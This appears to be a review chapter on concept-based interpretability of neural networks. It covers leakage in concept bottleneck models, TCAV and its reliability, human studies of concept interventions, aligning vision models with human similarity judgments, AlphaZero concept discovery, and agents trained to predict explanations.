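In the example, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether c₁ is really present removes 0.31 bits of it, whereas knowing the score for c₁ removes all 0.81.

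The networks that Parisini and colleagues trained on this task behaved much like the example. With λ = 1, the scores for c₁ already varied with the other concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, they followed the answer more closely than they followed c₁. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach f prevents them from passing this extra information to f, at least in a model whose halves train independently.

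### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the inequality into a concepts-task leakage score, CTL. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and k is the number of concepts:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)), and CTL = (1/k) Σᵢ CTLᵢ

In the example, both concepts score (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or 0.62. Their interconcept leakage score, ICL, does the same for information about other concepts:

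ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The two true concepts in the example are independent, so the second fraction is 0, and ICL is 0.67. Real scores are continuous, so the researchers estimated these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points.

The paper checks the measures against another sign of leakage, the gap in accuracy between a model given every true concept and a fresh copy of f trained on true concepts. Two models each identified over 99% of the concepts and gave the right answer about 99% of the time, but one had no gap and the other had a gap of 30 points. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models.

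Across eight datasets, six of them synthetic, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. The correlation for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. On the bird photographs, the correlation was 0.72 for CTL and 0.44 for the older measure. CTL's correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, where the score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the loss.

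Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and with λ above roughly 10 the models often learned the task badly. Removing concepts that the task needed raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear f on a nonlinear task raised it in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the network moved the missing calculation into the concept scores. A linear f is popular because people can read its weights, but it can make the concepts themselves less interpretable.

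Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed a different measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. It is I(y; ĉ | c), the information the scores add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. On the "either one" example it is exactly zero, since c₁ and c₂ together determine the answer. It therefore counts only information that no concept on the list supplies, while CTL also counts information that has moved from one concept's score into another's. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where it generally rose and fell with the amount of leakage they had put in.

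### Should leakage be removed?

Concept sets are normally incomplete outside the laboratory. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. A model trained for accuracy may encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. If a clinician then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

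*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training does not enforce a bottleneck. It rewards each score for predicting its concept but has no term that keeps other information out, so in the worst case a score could encode the entire image. In one test, the researchers trained models to name the shape of an object in a picture, using a list of concepts that covered other properties of the scene but not the shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model still named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, which it could hardly have done from the listed concepts.

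Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for each score's distance from a target that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. To see what other information remained in the scores, they withheld some properties relevant to the answer and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concepts already explained. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the minimal model at the strictest penalty setting.

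| Data | Leaked information, ordinary | Leaked information, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (scenes with one object) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

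Almudévar and colleagues argue that the fall in accuracy is not a defect, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts don't contain. The penalty worked completely on the two simple datasets but much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the leaked information remained.

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, a model without leakage will nearly always be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The goal should be to control where the extra information sits. Leakage is benign, in this account, when two conditions hold. The model keeps all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information stays in the part of the network that a correction overwrites. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to joint training, the label error after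 someone has replaced every predicted concept with its true value:

label error(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept error + λint · label error(f(g(x) with the true c put in), y)

The added term trains f with the true concepts as input, which encourages f to use them, and the rest of the network only has to supply information the concepts leave out.

The main test used the bird photographs with 22 concepts instead of 112. An independently trained model with almost no leakage named 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra activations without concept labels, trained with the added term, named 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about equally well, and supplying true concepts improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs to f with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two leak-free models trained from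 different random starting points (4.45). Without the added term, the overlap was 2.01.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can follow its reasoning. The gain of nearly 26 points means that information outside the 22 concepts turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least a quarter of the birds, and a user who reads the concept scores cannot tell what that information was. The overlap test covers only the largest weights and would miss the combined effect of hundreds of small ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems too strong, because a leak-free model's answer follows entirely from its listed concepts, even when it is wrong.

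Parisini and colleagues raise a further difficulty with concept embedding models, a popular leaky design that Espinosa Zarlenga also cites as responding well to corrections. These models store two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Because training includes simulated corrections, the network can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector is correct for that image. A correction then helps by selecting the vector with that information. Parisini and colleagues found this on two of five datasets, including the birds, so a model that improves when corrected may still not be using the concept as people do. The objection applies less to the model with 500 extra activations, where a correction changes only one number.

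The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate variable for whatever the concepts leave out, which would keep that information out of the concept scores without losing accuracy. The camps still disagree about whether people should rely on a model with such a variable. The answer probably depends on the stakes, which are higher for a cancer patient than for someone identifying a bird.

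### Showing what a concept covers

Even a leak-free score doesn't show which images the network counts as examples of the concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, designed a model that lets people inspect this. The model learns a fixed set of prototypes, each with a picture and a list of concepts. A face prototype, for example, might have the list "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". The model cuts an image into parts, matches each part to the most similar prototype, and assigns that prototype's concepts to the part.

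A person can check the table of prototypes by seeing whether each prototype's picture shows the concepts on its list. The table also defines each concept by examples, since the model counts something as "red" if it resembles any prototype with "red" on its list. Training rebuilds each prototype from its own picture so that the prototype can't hold information the picture lacks. Halfway through, training also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part.

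The design lost little accuracy compared with an ordinary bottleneck model. On birds, it identified 90.0% of concepts and 63.4% of species, against 89.9% and 63.6% for the ordinary model. On celebrity photographs, it identified 78.5% of concepts, against 81.3%. Colamonaco and colleagues then trained it on pairs of coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so some of its prototypes were wrong, such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

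The table doesn't explain how the neural network decides which new images resemble a prototype. For the birds, the researchers treated the whole photograph as a single part, so a prototype with "black wings" on its list doesn't show whether the network used the wings. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives people more to check.

### What happens when people use the concepts

Koh and colleagues had a computer supply the true labels, so their work doesn't show whether real users gain anything. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people worked with a concept bottleneck model and could change any concept's value with a slider.

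In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right on 70% of them. The seven who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, and the other five diagnosed 78.0% correctly. The doctors agreed with the model's first prediction on 65.6% of the images where they made changes and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them when they already disagreed with the model.

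The other study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model. The model predicted the best move from concepts describing the cards on the table. Some participants had a model that chose the best move in 98.9% of tests, and others had one that did so in 81.3%. Some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them.

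Seeing the concepts raised agreement with the model and the quality of play. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, they did so 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.1%. Changing the concepts raised agreement from 77.1% to 86.7% but had no statistically significant effect on the quality of play. Furby and colleagues warn that changing the concepts can lead people to trust the model too much.

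The benefit of simulated corrections also failed to carry over to people. In most conditions, participants' changes made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers. The clear exception was the weaker Blackjack model. One reason is that people often changed concepts to see what would happen. Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the 243 changes in the Blackjack study this way, and the other 83 as corrections of errors. They also suspect that the model weighed the concepts differently from the participants, so a true correction might not lead to the answer a person expected. Both studies are small, and people usually changed only two or three concepts, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

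### A language model trained on labelled concepts

Few datasets come with concept labels, and hiring experts to add them is expensive. The common substitute is to have a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) label the concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets and found that the model's labels sometimes differed markedly from expert annotations, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Classifiers trained on the model's labels often gave the right answer despite having learned the concepts poorly.

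Language models need more concept labels than human annotators could supply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. The team's labelling system, Atlas, drew hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. The team then trained a second model to label passages with these concepts, and it labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. Although the raw material was people's writing, software chose the concepts and decided where each one applied.

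Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, and its error on those tokens serves as the label error. The team also trained it for interpretability, following concept bottleneck models, which use a concept error to compare predicted concepts with their labels. The concept module sits just before the step that scores each possible next token. Because that step is linear, each token's score is exactly a sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added or turn a concept up or down.

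The model's predictions do not all pass through the labelled concepts, because 33,000 concepts cannot cover everything that text requires. Each prediction is an exact sum of contributions, some of which come from unlabelled "unknown" features and a remainder. Espinosa Zarlenga defends the same arrangement, and it has the same weakness here, since the unnamed contributions may matter most for a given output. Because the sum is exact, readers can at least see how large those contributions are.

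To rate the match between concepts and vocabulary, Madsen and colleagues ran a human study of how intelligible the concepts in the library were. They also used a "known concept alignment judge" to rate how well the directions the model had learned for the concepts matched the concepts' labels. They report that these ratings improved as they trained larger models with more computation, as did the accuracy of concept prediction and the share of the output that passed through concepts. If that holds, scale brings a model closer to a given vocabulary when training rewards it for using that vocabulary. These results are little evidence for or against the prediction by Hewitt and colleagues that concepts will diverge in models trained without such a reward.

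The best evidence of how much the concept module reduces performance comes from matched models trained with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. The reduction was small and did not grow with scale. The module takes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, which came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models had used between 2 and 16 times as much computation, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training.

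## Testing trained models against human concepts

The methods so far guide a model during training. Most models are trained without this guidance, but people may still want to know whether a trained model has a particular concept, such as "striped", and uses it as they do. A model's activations are not labeled with human concepts, so someone has to choose the concept and a way to look for it.

### A direction for "striped"

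Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user supply the concept as a set of examples. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the network's activations at one layer for each picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector. The next step is to ask whether the "zebra" score of a zebra photograph rises when its activations move in that direction:

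S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the photograph's activations at the chosen layer, h is the rest of the network up to its "zebra" score, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. S is the rate at which the score rises. The TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

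Suppose a layer has only two activations. The table gives invented gradients for four zebra photographs. It also gives S for two slightly different vectors, which could come from using two different sets of random pictures.

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S with v = (0.80, 0.60) | S with v = (0.78, 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
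| C | (1, −1.3) | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| D | (−1, 0.4) | −0.56 | −0.53 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The score depends only on the sign of S, so photograph C counts as much as photograph A, and a tiny change in the vector moves the score from 0.75 to 0.50.

Any two sets of pictures give some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras until this test removed it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that as more random pictures are used, the variance of the scores falls at first and then, in many settings, levels off. The paper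 attributes this to photographs whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, so that its sign keeps changing from one random set to the next.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks when they knew roughly what the networks relied on. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They estimated how much each network relied on the captions from its accuracy on pictures without them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty people tried to judge from pixel maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

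A high score shows that a concept is related to an answer, but other concepts may matter more. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score for a set of concepts, which is the share of the model's accuracy above chance that a classifier can recover from the concept scores alone. Its extreme example is a model that outputs whether an odd number of features are present. The full list of features has a completeness of 1. If one is missing, completeness drops to 0, because the others carry no information about the answer.

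The most useful result in the original paper may be a problem Kim and colleagues found in a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the network was sensitive to the signs doctors use. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV can find such a problem but can't correct the model, which the penalties and bottlenecks described earlier are designed to do.

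### What the examples decide

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) learned vectors for 32 concepts in the same scene-classification network from two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. They compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08. Both sets of vectors identified their concepts well in the collection they were learned from, so the usual check would not have alerted a user who had only one set.

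Two other methods had the same problem. One labels each neuron with a concept, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The other method explains an answer as a weighted sum of concepts. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that things appear more often in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise using examples that resemble the network's training data.

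They also found that many concepts were harder to predict from a network's features than the answers they were supposed to explain. The top five concepts for "bathroom", which included toilet and shower, were all harder to predict than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises showers first and infers the bathroom from them.

A classifier can score well even when it is trained without any examples of its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary classifier for a concept such as "horse" and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier with those mistakes as its "horse" examples. Over 148 concepts, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary ones 81%, where chance is 50%. The vectors from the two had an average similarity of 0.62. Some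 similarity was inevitable, because the second classifier's examples were the first one's mistakes, and an animal mistaken for a horse may share real features with horses. Still, an accuracy in the seventies is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is labelled with. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44 in this study, far higher than Ramaswamy and colleagues found for the same concept across two collections, although the two studies used different networks.

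*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) describes further ways in which a vector can mean something other than its label. A vector for "striped" may also encode "red", or "stripes on the left" if all the examples have stripes there. Vectors for the same concept in different layers may affect the output differently. The choice of negative examples can also change what a vector means, as it did substantially in a melanoma classifier. Nicolson and colleagues still think the method is worth using, but suggest using vectors from several layers and checking that the vectors for related concepts are as similar as a person would expect.

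### Which one does not belong

An odd-one-out test avoids naming a concept at all. A person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least, which also reveals the two that they group together. A vision model turns each picture into a point in a high-dimensional space and, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains, places similar things such as two sheep close together. The model's odd one out is the picture left over when the two closest are paired. A formula turns the similarities S into probabilities, here for the pair a, b out of i, j and k:

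p(a, b) = exp(S_ab / τ) / [exp(S_ij / τ) + exp(S_ik / τ) + exp(S_jk / τ)]

If the similarity is 2 for dog and fish, 1 for dog and chair, and 0 for fish and chair, then with τ = 1 the model has a 0.67 probability of pairing dog with fish and rejecting chair.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used this test to measure the gap between models and people and to train models to close it. Their data came from THINGS, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures, drawn from pictures of 1,854 objects. SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, agreed with people on 44.2% of the choices. The team learned a linear transformation of its representations that raised this to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by people's own consistency. They trained on estimates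 of how people's choices would divide, rather than on the raw choices, so that the transformed model would also learn which triplets people find ambiguous.

This transformed model then served as a teacher, giving probabilities for 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Most triplets were chosen so that two photographs came from one cluster of similar pictures and the third from another. Student models were trained to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. People therefore supplied judgments only for the 1,854 objects.

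To test the student models, the team collected new judgments from 473 people on ImageNet pictures. The table gives the range across models, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33%.

| Triplet | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories, such as an animal, a plant and a tool | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
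| Three pictures from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models were weakest on broad distinctions. One standard classifier initially placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background, but after training it placed them near other animals. A model that has learned the average judgment will match a majority more often than a person with quirks does, so the student models' scores above the human figure don't show that they are more humanlike than people.

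The aligned models also tended to be more uncertain where people took longer to respond. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The training data contained no response times, so this is better evidence that the models group things as people do than the matching choices are.

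The models also improved on several other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave each model one labelled example per class and tested it on ten image collections, and accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. Every model also became more accurate on tests whose training and test pictures came from different subtypes of a class. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers caution that their models ignore the context of a judgment, that similarity may vary between cultures, and that perfect agreement with flawed human judgments may not be desirable.

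Another limit is that people don't give reasons for their choices. Someone who rejects the chair may be thinking "alive" or "has eyes", and the answer fits both, just as the rabbit fit several meanings of "gavagai". The broad range of gains suggests that the models learned a useful arrangement of categories, but the test cannot show which features that arrangement is based on.

### Looking in the same place

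When people have marked the relevant part of each picture, an auditor can compare those marks with a model's attribution maps. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, compute two measures for each picture and average them over a whole dataset. If H is the region a person marked and S the region the map highlights, the first measure is their overlap:

overlap = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

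The second, the pointing game, asks only whether the single most important point on the map lies inside H.

The first test used pictures of digits with a coloured square in the corner. One network was trained on squares whose colour matched the digit, and the other on squares with random colours. Both scored above 98% on test pictures with matching colours. But the point most important to the network's prediction was on the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. The first network's accuracy also dropped to 46.1% when the colours were random.

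They then trained networks to recognise smiles. In one training set, hair colour predicted smiling by a ratio of 100 to 1. The resulting network scored 93.6% on photographs with a similar bias, but its most important point was never on the mouth. A network trained on balanced data had its most important point on the mouth in 26.3% of photographs. That is still low, presumably because cheeks and eyes also show a smile, so a low percentage alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Three more networks trained on the balanced data had almost identical accuracy, yet one mainly used the mouth, one the nose, and the third both.

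The largest test covered 195 ImageNet classifiers and used the dataset's bounding boxes as the human marks. It found no new shortcut in any particular model. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some accurate models had low overlap and some less accurate ones had high overlap, so the scores provide information that accuracy alone does not. Overlap did not correlate with how well a model learned new categories from one example each. Bang and colleagues note that the images in that task were small and mostly showed a single object, so good localisation may not have helped much.

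Comparisons between models are reliable only within limits. The work on decoy digits showed that attribution methods disagree, and here plain gradients gave overlaps of 0 to 0.2 while Grad-CAM gave 0.1 to 0.6. Transformers, which process a picture in square patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their gradient maps are blocky.

The audit also cannot detect a shortcut inside the marked region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises apples only by their red colour. Its map would lie on the apple, but the model would fail on a green one. This kind of audit therefore tests which parts of an image a model relies on, which is necessary but far from sufficient for sharing a visual concept.

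### When people lack the concept

All these tests start with a human concept or judgment and look for it in the model. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, even though it was trained without human games. But these tests can only find what people already know.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero beyond those humans already have. AlphaZero picks a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, they took the line of play it preferred and some lines it rejected, then solved for a sparse vector (one with mostly zero entries) that scores the preferred line above the rejected ones at every step. The vector represents whatever the preferred line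 has more of, so the concept doesn't have to be named beforehand.

Most vectors found this way are of no use to a person, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another player could learn. The team chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only novel concepts, meaning those whose vectors the team could rebuild more accurately from the activations of AlphaZero's games than from those of human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder.

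Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
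| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters' score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king. This later made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. The same grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

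The study is too small to show much more than that such teaching is possible. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, which the team acknowledges but thinks less likely in players of this level. When the team taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared its progress with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so the study cannot separate learning a concept from learning to play more like AlphaZero in general.

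The researchers could not fully explain the concepts. They describe the one behind the queen sacrifice as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but warn that this description may not capture it. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and the evidence that they learned was how they played new positions. Performance on new cases is also the best evidence available that a model has learned a concept.

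If someone had penalised AlphaZero for departing from human ideas about the value of a queen, it might well have missed that sacrifice. This is a reason to be careful about using human concepts as a training target, but it applies more strongly in some domains than in others. People made the categories "zebra" and "animal", so a model that groups lizards with fruit is wrong by the only standard there is, and teaching it the human grouping made it better at other tasks. The result of a chess game does not depend on human concepts. Medicine lies between the two. The retinopathy network also departed from expert practice, but there the doctor seems to have been right, since the network was overgrading mild cases. In both chess and retinopathy, it took evidence about outcomes, such as the strength of the resulting position or grading errors, to settle whether the model or the expert was right.

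## Game-playing agents told which feature mattered

In the methods so far, people supplied marks, labels or examples, but people more often explain things in sentences. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind, used sentences to train reinforcement learning agents, which try actions in a simulated world and adjust themselves to collect more reward. A reward shows that a choice was right but not which feature made it right, so an agent can easily learn the wrong rule.

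The task is an odd-one-out puzzle, like the test used above to compare models' similarity judgments with people's, except that only one answer earns the reward. The agent starts in a room with four objects. One object differs from the rest in a single feature, such as being green when the others are purple. The other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find the one without a match.

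In the two-dimensional version, the agent sees the room from above, and the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position (such as in a corner or against a wall). In the three-dimensional version, the objects vary in size instead of shape, and the agent has a first-person view and often has to remember objects that are out of sight.

### Predicting the reason

At each step, the agent's network combines the current image with its memory of earlier steps and produces a vector of 512 numbers. Several small output networks, called heads, take this vector as input. One head chooses the next action and another estimates future reward. The team added a head that generates a sentence word by word.

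The agent learns to predict two kinds of sentence. When it is next to an object, the target is a description, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After it picks an object, the target is a reason, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, the reason lists the features that the object shares with others. Software that knows the rules of the task fills in these templates. Training minimises

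reinforcement learning loss + λ · Σₜ −log p(wₜ)

where p(wₜ) is the probability the agent gives to word t of the correct sentence. The team set λ so that the two parts were about equally large early in training, which meant 0.033 in most experiments.

If an agent has picked the right object and can predict the template, only the last word of the reason is uncertain. The two-dimensional rooms have 40 feature words (19 colours, 11 shapes, 6 textures and 4 kinds of position), so guessing among them gives a loss of log 40, or 3.69. If the 512 numbers encode the object's own four features, the loss falls to log 4, or 1.39. It falls to 0 only if they also encode which of the four is unique. The agent needs the same information to choose correctly, and the action head takes the same 512 numbers as input.

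The sentence never enters the network as an input, so the agent needs no explanations once training is over.

### What the sentences added

In two dimensions, agents trained with sentences picked the right object 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In three dimensions, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. In two dimensions, the agents trained without sentences fully learned only position, the easiest feature, and partly learned colour. They did poorly when shape or texture mattered.

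These gains are much larger than those in the language studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed, where predicting explanations had not improved accuracy. The team ran several controls to see where the gains came from:

- Agents that predicted randomly chosen sentences did no better than agents without sentences.
- True sentences about the room that ignored what the agent was doing led to much slower learning in the basic task and to none in a harder task.
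- Reconstructing the image, which gives the network far more to predict, was neither necessary nor sufficient.
- Separate lessons, in which the agent had to fetch, say, the red object, barely helped with the odd-one-out task.

The sentences therefore helped only when they fitted the situation, and extra training signal alone did not provide the benefit. The benefit also depended on how difficult the features were. When only position and colour ever mattered, agents learned just as fast without sentences. In the main task, agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the choices. This is consistent with the sentence head building features that the action head then uses, but does not prove it.

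### Three rules that fit the same rewards

The most informative experiment made the training data ambiguous. In every training room, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and the other three matched, so an agent could earn full reward by choosing on any one of these features. In the test rooms, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, while the fourth had no unique feature, so an agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

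The team trained one group of agents without sentences. Three other groups predicted descriptions and reasons that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The table shows how often agents picked the object that was unique in a given feature.

| Feature | Agents without sentences | Agents with sentences about that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
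| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The rewards fitted all three rules equally well, so only the sentences distinguished between them. Agents without sentences tended to choose by colour. Agents given sentences about texture chose by texture more than five times as often as agents without sentences.

This is evidence that the agents learned the concept, and not only the wording, because the test scores the objects they pick. An agent could have minimised both parts of the loss by predicting perfect sentences about shape while choosing objects by colour. That would be style imitation, and a test of the sentences alone would miss it. But in rooms where the two rules lead to different objects, the agents mostly chose by shape.

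The experiment provides less evidence about how the sentences had this effect. They may have worked as reasons, or they may only have made one feature easier for the action head to extract. Neural networks tend to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to extract, as the untaught agents did with colour. The second account seems more likely, since the agents started with no knowledge of language and "because" was a fixed word in the template. The team acknowledges that predictions in some form other than language might work as well. Each group also predicted both descriptions and reasons, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A description that names only the shape is close to the concept labels in a bottleneck model, but the network here can ignore it.

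The sentences explain the reward, not the agent's own decisions. An agent that picked the horizontal-striped object for its colour would still get the target "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped."

### Learning to run an experiment

In a harder task, the agent had to discover which feature mattered. Each episode had four rounds, and a single feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward in all of them. In the first three rounds, no object was unique, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change one feature of one object per round. If it turned an object red, picked it up and received a reward, colour was the feature that mattered. The reward for a correct choice was 1 in these rounds and 10 in the last, when the wand was disabled and a different object was unique in each feature.

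In the easy version, the objects started out identical in each feature, so the agent could pick the object it had just changed. In the hard version, two objects shared each feature value. With two red and two blue objects, for example, turning a red one blue left the other red one unique, so the agent had to pick an object it had not changed.

Agents trained with sentences succeeded 96.9% of the time in the easy version and 90.5% in the hard one, while agents trained without them stayed at about 24% in both. The reasons in this task also named the hidden feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Without these reasons, agents learned nothing in the hard version, even if they predicted descriptions. Agents therefore got a lot of help in training, but at test time no sentence named the feature that mattered, so they had to find it with the wand.

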